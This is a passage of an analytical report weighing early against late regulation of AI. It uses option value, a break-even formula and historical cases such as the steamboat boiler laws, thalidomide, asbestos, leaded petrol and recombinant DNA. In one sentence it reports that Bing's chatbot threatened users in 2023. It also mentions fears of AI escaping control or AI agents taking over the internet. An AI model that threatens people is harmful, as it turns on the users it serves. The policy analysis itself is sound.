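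### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more exact argument for waiting, based on option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for land that people can develop but never restore. Claude Henry independently described the same effect in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

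Suppose a dam would earn $100 million but permanently flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million, and a survey will show which within a year. Waiting a year would reduce the dam's earnings by $5 million.

- If the government decides now, it will build the dam, because the valley is worth $90 million on average and the expected gain is $10 million.
- If it waits, it will build only if the valley proves worthless. It then has a half chance of gaining $95 million and a half chance of gaining nothing, for an average of $47.5 million.

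Waiting is worth $37.5 million more, even though building at once looked worthwhile. In general, if *X* is the uncertain net gain from a step that nobody can undo, learning the truth before deciding is worth

E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0),

where E means the average over all possibilities. Here *X* is either 100 or −80, so this is 50 − 10 = $40 million, from which the government must subtract an average delay cost of $2.5 million.

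Opponents of early rules see a strict law as the step that is hard to reverse, because Congress may take decades to correct it. Congress took 38 years, for example, to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause on food additives. People who want a ban see building a superintelligence as the step that is hard to reverse, and a ban as a way to learn more before deciding whether to take it. Option value therefore does not always favour leaving a technology unrestricted. In Arrow and Fisher's example, keeping the choice open meant not developing the land.

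Other things equal, the argument favours whichever step is easier to undo. Congress can repeal a law, whereas extinction is permanent, so the argument supports acting early if extinction is a serious possibility. It doesn't show how likely extinction is, or what would be lost while a ban was in force.

Waiting also has to produce information, as the survey does. A ban might stop some of the experiments that would show whether it was necessary. But leaving companies alone may not produce much information either if they don't publish what they find.

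### Learning while adoption goes slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman model this kind of learning mathematically in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Industries decide when to adopt a technology that raises productivity but may prove harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. In the model, society does best when adoption is gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

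Companies in the model do not adopt the technology at the best rate because other people bear some of the damage. A rule that treats all industries alike helps but generally does not fully correct this. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, results from an earlier version of the model supported combining a tax on the technology with limits on its use in particular industries.

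In this model, a government that wants to learn before it commits should restrain adoption in the meantime. But Acemoglu and Lensman study the adoption of a technology, not the training of more powerful versions. Their conclusion also depends on how society learns. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slower adoption means slower learning. It may then be better to adopt faster and be ready to stop, but only if people can still stop once they have found the harm.

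### When an early rule pays for itself

Suppose an early rule costs *c* a year for *T* years, after which the government would have had enough evidence to act anyway. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *q* the chance that a real danger strikes before a late rule could take effect, *e* the share of the loss that the early rule would avert, and *L* the loss. The early rule pays if

*cT* < *p* × *q* × *e* × *L*.

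Suppose *c* is $100 billion, *T* is three years, *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The rule costs $300 billion and averts 1 percent of *L* on average, so it breaks even if *L* is $30 trillion, roughly a year of American economic output. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $30 trillion |
| The danger is less likely to be real (*p* = 0.01) | $300 trillion |
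| A late rule is more likely to come too late (*q* = 0.43) | $14 trillion |
| The rule averts little of the loss (*e* = 0.05) | $300 trillion |
| The rule stays ten years longer if the danger proves unreal | $120 trillion |
| A reporting rule costs $1 billion a year and averts little (*e* = 0.05) | $3 trillion |

The two sides disagree about every input. Yudkowsky and Soares would put *p* close to 1 for any superintelligence built with present methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound way to choose a number. The value of *q* depends on how fast governments move. In the earlier calculation, a law that took three years had an 18 percent chance of coming after a catastrophe if the danger stayed constant, and a 43 percent chance if the danger doubled every year.

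Narayanan and Kapoor would probably give *e* a low value for most restrictions on who may have powerful AI. They think such restrictions could even make catastrophe more likely by concentrating control of AI. If a restriction does so, *e* is negative, and however large the possible loss, it would not justify the restriction. Supporters of bans and chip controls answer that frontier training needs thousands of chips, which officials can find and count.

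Opponents count in *c* the medicines and products that a rule would delay, while supporters expect a well-drafted rule to leave most useful AI alone. The loss *L* can outweigh every other term. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $1 million, extinction is a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the $300 billion rule is worth adopting even if there is only about a 1 in 2,700 chance that the danger is real. Critics see this as a fault in the method, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any restriction. Supporters can fairly reply that leaving extinction out of the calculation would be a stranger mistake.

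### Red flags and road locomotives

The standard warning against early rules is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, or Red Flag Act. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines that could weigh 12 tons or more, blocked narrow roads and frightened horses. Railway companies and the horse-carriage trade lobbied for strict limits because both stood to lose business.

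When inventors built much lighter cars in the 1880s and 1890s, the law still treated them as locomotives. Parliament had relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, but it did not free light cars from the old speed limits until 1896, when it raised the maximum to 14 miles an hour. People who object to compute thresholds expect them to restrict AI systems very different from those they were written for, much as the locomotive rules restricted light cars.

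Critics blame the Act for Britain's late start in making cars. It probably did some harm, but the first practical petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so it held them back for about ten of its thirty-one years. France and Germany also had talented engineers, and Britain still became one of Europe's largest carmakers before the First World War. Road engines had already killed people when the Act was passed, so it was not purely speculative. The main mistake was keeping the same limits after the machines had changed, which an expiry date might have prevented.

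### Peltzman and the drugs that never appeared

The US drug law of 1962, which followed the thalidomide disaster, provides better evidence about the drawbacks of requiring approval in advance. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the law also required them to prove that it worked before they could sell it.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the 1962 drug law. He predicted about 41, but companies introduced about 16. He concluded that the law had kept few useless drugs off the market and had hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have.

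His estimate of the benefits is the weakest part because it relied heavily on what people bought, and doctors and patients often can't tell whether a drug works. That difficulty was the reason for the law. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins challenged his measure of the benefits in 1975. The government also reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or nearly a third. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market was already removing ineffective drugs.

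The fall in new drugs had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had not adopted the same law. The American rule therefore seems to have reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman's comparison suggests.

The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced AI, so it might have similar effects. The loss would be hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt system would have helped.

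### How often alarms are false

In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They judged only four to be false alarms: the feared swine flu epidemic of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others were real risks, risks that scientists still disputed, alarms that never led to regulation, or choices between one risk and another.

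Even the four genuine cases sometimes did harm. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and investigators linked the vaccine to cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. In 1977 the US government proposed banning saccharin because it had caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label until 2000.

Four out of 88 is under 5 percent, but that does not mean 95 percent of early rules are justified. Hansen and Tickner started from critics' complaints, not a representative sample of early rules, and a risk still in dispute may prove to be a false alarm. They also asked only whether the danger was real, not whether the rule's benefits outweighed its burdens. The Red Flag Act would pass their test because road engines were dangerous. The review is therefore good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false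 alarms, but weak evidence that early rules are well designed.

### Who produces the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof is easier to meet for some risks than for others. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot insults people, but not how millions of chatbots will change a society. If a kind of disaster has never happened before, there is also no record of it to use as evidence. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions, which had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

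Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy had industry ties that the proposal did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

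Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

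The comparison with AI is imperfect. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the tobacco industry was denying it. The evidence that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity is much thinner. AI companies have also taken a different public position from the tobacco industry's. According to Boak, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for more government oversight, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The history of tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for proof is doing so.

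More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 process measures and found that in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

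Opponents may object that reporting duties are a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that it was needed. That is mostly convincing, though a new agency may also look for more to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two sides are close on process rules.

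Much of the remaining disagreement is about substantive rules. A pause at 10^25 operations and a requirement that chips stop working when their licence expires are both clearly substantive. Requiring chips to report how their owners use them is closer to a process rule, and governments could use the reports to see who was training large models while deciding whether to limit those models.

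## Rules that followed deaths

The US Congress passed its first safety law for an industry in 1838, after years of steamboat explosions. The histories of steamboats, medicines, asbestos and leaded petrol are documented well enough to test whether law follows harm. In each case it helps to date the first credible warning, the first mass harm, the first binding rule and the first rule that worked. The last two are dated separately because a government can pass a law that does almost nothing.

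### Twenty-two years of exploding boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in Ohio on 9 June 1816, nine years after commercial steamboats began running, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The next year a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves to release steam when the pressure got too high. One valve would be in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposal.

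Congress also passed up several chances to regulate steamboat boilers. After the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, members of the House discussed outlawing high-pressure engines but let the matter drop. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed perhaps 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. In their reports of 1836 and 1837 they recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress still did nothing.

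*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates travel and explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries. Its figures imply that boilers exploded there more than 70 times between 1825 and 1837, which counts against the claim that a disaster is enough to bring a law.

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the Moselle, one of the fastest steamboats on the rivers, exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81 (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*) to 151 (Langlois and colleagues). Explosions on two other boats that spring killed more than 100 people each, according to *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* (Voulgaris). The Steamboat Act became law on 7 July, 73 days after the Moselle exploded and 22 years after the first deadly explosion. The Senate had already passed a bill in January, so the disaster prompted only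 the House to act.

Some lawmakers wanted to ban high-pressure engines until people understood the explosions better, which would have been a pause in the sense used here. Boats on the western rivers depended on these engines, but Langlois and colleagues point out that low-pressure boilers, mostly in the east, had injured more people in the years before 1832. A ban might therefore have stopped much of the western traffic while leaving a large part of the danger in place. People who want governments to wait for evidence can fairly cite this case.

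### Why the first Act failed

Under the U.S. Congress' 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, federal district judges appointed the inspectors. An inspector had to say whether, in his opinion, a boiler was "sound and fit for use". The Act did not define those words or prescribe a method for deciding, so two inspectors could disagree about the same boiler without either breaking the law.

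Most judges knew little about boilers. To prevent bias, the Act also barred anyone with a financial interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector, but this excluded many of the people who understood them. An inspector's only pay for the work was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, so in a port with several inspectors, a strict one could lose business to a lenient one.

According to Langlois and colleagues, inspections were often careless and sometimes fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler, because a weak one may appear sound until it is under pressure. If a boat failed inspection, the law provided almost no way to stop it from running.

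One of the Act's few precise rules may have made explosions more likely. It required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But on most boats the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. White argues that with the valve open, the remaining water boiled away. Boiler metal overheats and weakens when water no longer covers it.

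The Act also relied on punishment. A court had to presume negligence if a boiler burst, and a crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

Langlois and colleagues looked for any effect of the 1838 Act on explosions or deaths and found none.

### A second law and a third

On 28 July 1852 the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. The House passed a new steamboat bill on 25 August by 147 votes to 27, according to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*, and it became law on 30 August, 33 days after the fire. Congress had been under pressure to act for longer than those 33 days. White found that newspapers had been calling explosions a national disgrace since about 1850, and western boat owners had their own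 reasons for wanting a better inspection system.

The new Act required inspectors to test each boiler instead of relying on opinion. They had to fill it with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. In this test, a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding. The Act also limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, gave inspectors salaries, required engineers and pilots to hold licences, and made manufacturers stamp iron plates with the quality of the iron.

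Langlois and colleagues estimated the Act's effect with a regression, which separates the influence of several factors on an outcome. In simplified form,

ln *R* = *a* + *bt* + *rD* + other factors,

where *R* is the number of explosions per million miles that people travelled, *t* is time, and *D* is 0 before 1853 and 1 from then on. The coefficient *r* came out at −1.049. Since e^(−1.049) is about 0.35, explosions were about 65 percent rarer than the earlier trend and the other factors would predict. For deaths, *r* was −1.755, a fall of about 83 percent.

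The coefficient *b* was also negative, because travel had been getting safer since the 1820s as builders improved their boilers. Langlois and colleagues calculate that if the trend before the law had continued, there would have been 0.0037 explosions per million miles in 1860. The actual rate was already 0.0022 in 1853. So the law seems to have brought an improvement that was already under way forward by at least seven years. Some of the drop may instead be due to a pump that kept working while the boat stood still, which had come into wide use shortly before 1852.

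White's count is less favorable to the law, with 28 boats exploding in each of the periods 1847–51 and 1853–57. The estimates of Langlois and colleagues imply 68 explosions in the first period and 29 in the second, on the western rivers alone. The sources differ mainly on the years before the law, and the figure from Langlois and colleagues for those years is probably better because they used ship directories to correct older counts drawn from newspapers and government reports.

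The law was slow to cover all steamboats. It came into force on 1 January 1853, four months after it passed, and Congress let inspectors excuse some owners for another 90 days, according to Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*. A supporter boasted in Scientific American that no passenger had died on the western rivers in the law's first seven months. Langlois and colleagues estimate that explosions there killed 238 people in 1852, 10 in 1853 and 114 in 1854. White found that nearly all the boats that exploded between 1853 and 1857 were built before the Act, and its construction standards did not apply to them. A requirement that applied only to new AI chips would likewise leave existing chips uncovered.

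The 1852 Act also put nobody in charge of its nine regional supervisors, and it exempted freight boats and tugs. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, though it could legally carry only 376. Most were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Because the captain was in a hurry, a mechanic had patched a damaged boiler that needed more extensive repairs. As many as 1,800 people died. White thinks following the 1852 Act would probably have prevented the disaster, so the main failure was in enforcement.

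Congress created a central inspection service with a single head on 28 February 1871, almost six years later. Over the 30 years after the 1852 Act, the death rate on steamboats fell about 31-fold, from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018). Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. Central control did not guarantee honest inspections. *Written in Blood* (Voulgaris, 2026) recounts that the General Slocum passed inspection a month before it caught fire in New York in 1904, killing more than 1,000 people.

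### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1933 officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were already warning that the 1906 drug law was too weak. It mostly dealt with impure drugs and false labels, and a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement in June 1933. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and March 1937, but none became law.

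In the autumn of 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol. Selling it as a "solution" would have broken no federal law.

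President Roosevelt signed the new Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths and five years after Copeland's first bill. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin treat the tragedy as an important cause of the law, but one that depended on officials and campaigners who were already working for reform and could explain what the deaths meant.

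The bill's history supports that view. The Senate had twice passed a drug bill before anyone took the elixir, so Congress might well have reformed the law without the disaster. But the most important provision, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, entered the bill only after the deaths. A law passed in the summer of 1937 would probably have been weaker. The disaster may therefore have affected the law's content more than its chances of passing.

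The 1938 Act protected most Americans from the next drug disaster, thalidomide. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors later gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 babies around the world were born with severe defects. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. The application would have taken effect automatically after 60 days, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly found the safety evidence incomplete. She had still not approved it in November 1961, when the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to the birth defects. The company had meanwhile given millions of tablets to American doctors as an experiment, and at least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

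Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill since April 1961, mainly because he thought prices were too high. The bill was in trouble until July 1962, when the Washington Post ran an article about Kelsey. President Kennedy signed the resulting amendments on 10 October 1962, 87 days after the article and about 11 months after Lenz's warning. They ended automatic approval and tightened the rules for experiments on patients, both of which addressed weaknesses the thalidomide case had revealed. They also required proof that a drug works, which had little to do with thalidomide because thalidomide did help people sleep. Peltzman later tried to measure the effects of this requirement.

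Other countries took much longer to respond to the same disaster. Britain passed its Medicines Act in October 1968, almost seven years after Lenz's warning. West Germany, which had far more victims than the United States, did not pass a law requiring companies to prove their drugs safe and effective until 1976, nearly 15 years after the warning.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The harm from an explosion is obvious at once, but asbestos fibres scar the lungs and cause cancers that may take 20 to 50 years to appear, so no single disaster forced governments to act.

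In the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), David Gee and Morris Greenberg trace the warnings about asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths at a textile factory. British officials looked again in 1911 and 1917 and decided they had too little evidence to act. By 1918 some American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

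The British government commissioned a proper survey only in the late 1920s. It found lung scarring in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Within two years the government introduced the Asbestos Regulations of 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning. The regulations required dust control in factories but were poorly enforced, and they did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who used the products. In 1955 Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer, and by 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer. Britain banned the last type still in use in November 1999. Two decades later mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, because of fibres they had breathed in long before the ban.

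Leaded petrol had a sudden disaster early on, but the response did not last. Herbert Needleman and David Gee describe what happened in the 2013 volume of *Late Lessons*. General Motors' researchers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust could build up along busy roads. Two years later, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning, and dozens more fell ill, some with violent hallucinations.

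Several cities and states banned leaded petrol within weeks, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while a federal committee investigated. The committee had seven months to compare small groups of drivers and garage workers. It found no clear signs of poisoning and concluded in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a prohibition. It also warned that wider use might cause harm that a short study would miss, and asked for more publicly funded research. Sales resumed, and for most of the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research. The false reassurance delayed action by about half a century.

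The Environmental Protection Agency first limited lead in petrol in 1973, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. The reasons included health, but lead also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994) reported that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Less lead in food cans also contributed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning.

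### The lags compared

The table's second column shows the time from the disaster that preceded the rule or, for the slow harms, from the first report of several deaths. The third column shows the time from the first warning. For thalidomide, the first warning was a December 1960 letter in a medical journal that reported nerve damage in adults.

| Rule | Time since the harm | Time since the first warning | Result |
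|---|---|---|---|
| US Steamboat Act, 1838 | 73 days | 22 years | No measurable effect |
| US Steamboat Act, 1852 | 33 days | 36 years | Explosions well below the earlier trend |
| US steamboat inspection service, 1871 | 5 years 10 months | 54 years 8 months | Central enforcement, with lapses |
| US drug law, 1938 | 8 months | 5 years | Kept thalidomide off general sale |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | 11 months | 1 year 9 months | Closed gaps in a working law |
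| British asbestos rules, 1931 | 25 years | 33 years | Factories only, poorly enforced |
| British asbestos ban, 1999 | 93 years | 101 years | Ended new use |
| US limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | 49 years | 51 years | Lead use began to fall |
| US ban on leaded petrol, 1996 | 71 years | 73 years | Ended use in road vehicles |

Congress usually passed a law within a year of a sudden disaster. The exception was the Sultana, which killed more people than any other single disaster covered here but drew the slowest response of any sudden disaster. Most of the rules came decades after the first warning. The drug laws came much sooner, perhaps because the FDA already employed people whose job was to find gaps in the law and ask Congress to close them.

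The first rule passed after a disaster was often weak. Congress passed a law within three months of the Moselle steamboat disaster, but passengers waited more than 14 years, and hundreds more died, before a law had a measurable effect. On the same timeline, an AI disaster in late 2026 would lead to a first law within three months and an effective one in about 2041.

The chance that a law arrives before a catastrophe depends heavily on the lag between the warning and the law. The earlier calculation assumed an average of one warning a year and one catastrophe every 20 years. With a lag of eight and a half months, as for the 1938 drug law, the law would have about a 92 percent chance of coming first. If the lag were 14 years and 8 months, the time from the Moselle explosion to the day the 1852 Act took effect, the chance would be about 46 percent, even if the danger never grew.

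### Cases chosen because something went wrong

The four cases can't show how often governments act before harm occurs, because each technology was chosen for this comparison because it killed people. Suppose governments regulate 60 of 100 dangerous technologies in time, and the other 40 cause disasters. A historian who starts from disasters will study only those 40 and find that the law came late in every case. She would find the same if governments had regulated only five in time.

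AI Impacts' catalogue of warning signs has the same limitation, because it lists events that activists used to argue for new policies. It includes nuclear accidents, for example, but would not include a reactor design that regulators rejected before anyone built it. Thalidomide in the United States is a rare case in which people could see what an early rule had prevented, because other countries had approved the drug.

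Lists of this kind can also lead readers to overestimate the chance that the next disaster will bring a law, because people tend to remember the disasters that did. The Moselle is remembered because a law followed, but few people remember the Aetna or most of the 70 or more explosions on the western rivers in the 13 years before the Moselle's.

A better method would start from a list of dangers, whether or not anything had gone wrong. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did this for another purpose in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They compiled almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States had regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, although earlier writers who relied on a few prominent cases had argued that one side or the other was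 clearly more cautious. The study did not record whether each rule came before or after the harm, so it does not give the missing rate. Someone could estimate that rate from a similar sample by dating the first serious harm and the first effective rule for each risk.

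## Restrictions that came before the harm

A list of early restrictions has the opposite bias from a list of disasters, so neither can show how often governments act in time. But one clear case refutes the claim that nobody restricts a technology until it has killed people, and several may show which technologies people manage to restrict.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and joining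 DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. Nobody had fallen ill, and the signatories acknowledged that the danger was only potential.

As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made rules of this kind a condition of its grants.

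The moratorium was voluntary, so only the 1976 guidelines count as an early rule, and they applied only to people who took federal money. Local committees reviewed the experiments. NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. But in 1977 *Science* reported that a team in San Francisco had used a DNA carrier before NIH certified it. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Congress considered several bills that would have covered private companies too, but passed none.

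Further research suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to cause epidemics, and NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Much of the original fear seems to have been a false alarm, but the rules seem to have done little damage. Scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Congress took 38 years to correct the Delaney Clause. NIH moved faster probably in large part because it could revise its own guidelines without a vote.

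### Blinding lasers, Antarctica and orbit

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They added it to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets its members agree on rules for particular weapons. No army was known to have blinded soldiers with such a weapon on any scale. But a Chinese company had offered to sell a portable laser that could injure eyes at arms fairs that year, and the US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle.

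The protocol does not provide for inspections. It also allows nearly everything armies wanted to do with lasers, including measuring distances, guiding bombs and destroying optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser that autumn. No country is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon since.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. The closest Antarctica had come to a battle was in 1952, when Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The twelve original members gave up very little, because nobody had found a military use for Antarctica that justified the expense, and the treaty set aside territorial claims without requiring anyone to withdraw them. The treaty has held for more than 60 years, and members can send observers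 to any station at any time.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. No state had stationed a bomb in space by then, although an American nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific had damaged several satellites in 1962. Few generals wanted to station one there, because an orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, and a missile on the ground is cheaper to maintain. The treaty lets parties visit one another's bases on the Moon, but no such bases exist, and it gives parties no right to inspect satellites.

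The Soviet Union tested the limits of the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit by deploying a missile that could send a warhead into partial orbit. American officials decided that this was not a violation, since the warhead would come down before completing a circuit. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. If the American claim is true, the ban may face its first serious test, because a country now sees a military use for such a weapon.

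### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning a human being, and in January 1998 European countries opened a treaty against human cloning for signature. Germany had already banned human cloning in 1990. In 2001 a court ruled that Britain's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament outlawed reproductive cloning within three weeks. AI Impacts rates the harm in this case as none.

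The United States still has no federal statute against producing cloned babies. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but senators could not agree on whether a ban should also cover cloned embryos made for research. Almost everyone opposed producing cloned babies, but some people valued the research.

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. It is hard to say how much the laws contributed, because cloning is also difficult and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and researchers did not announce the first monkeys cloned by the same method until 2018. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have other treatments. Inspectors might not notice an attempt in a private clinic, but a genetic test would quickly show whether a child was a clone.

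A ban that most scientists support can still fail if one of them ignores it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although scientists widely agreed that it was too early to try. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It came after attacks like those of the Japanese army, which killed at least thousands of people by spreading plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. But no one has ever deliberately caused a pandemic, so the convention came before that harm.

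The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so President Nixon's government saw little use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. Negotiators also left an inspection system out of the Biological Weapons Convention. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

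The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets.

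### Whether nuclear control came early

Physicists tried to control nuclear weapons before any existed. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their results on uranium secret. A team in Paris published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several studies of this period. In one, Katja Grace concludes that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best, though his efforts probably encouraged later censorship. In another, Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies penetrated the much tighter secrecy of the wartime bomb project. In 1944 Niels Bohr appealed unsuccessfully to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control.

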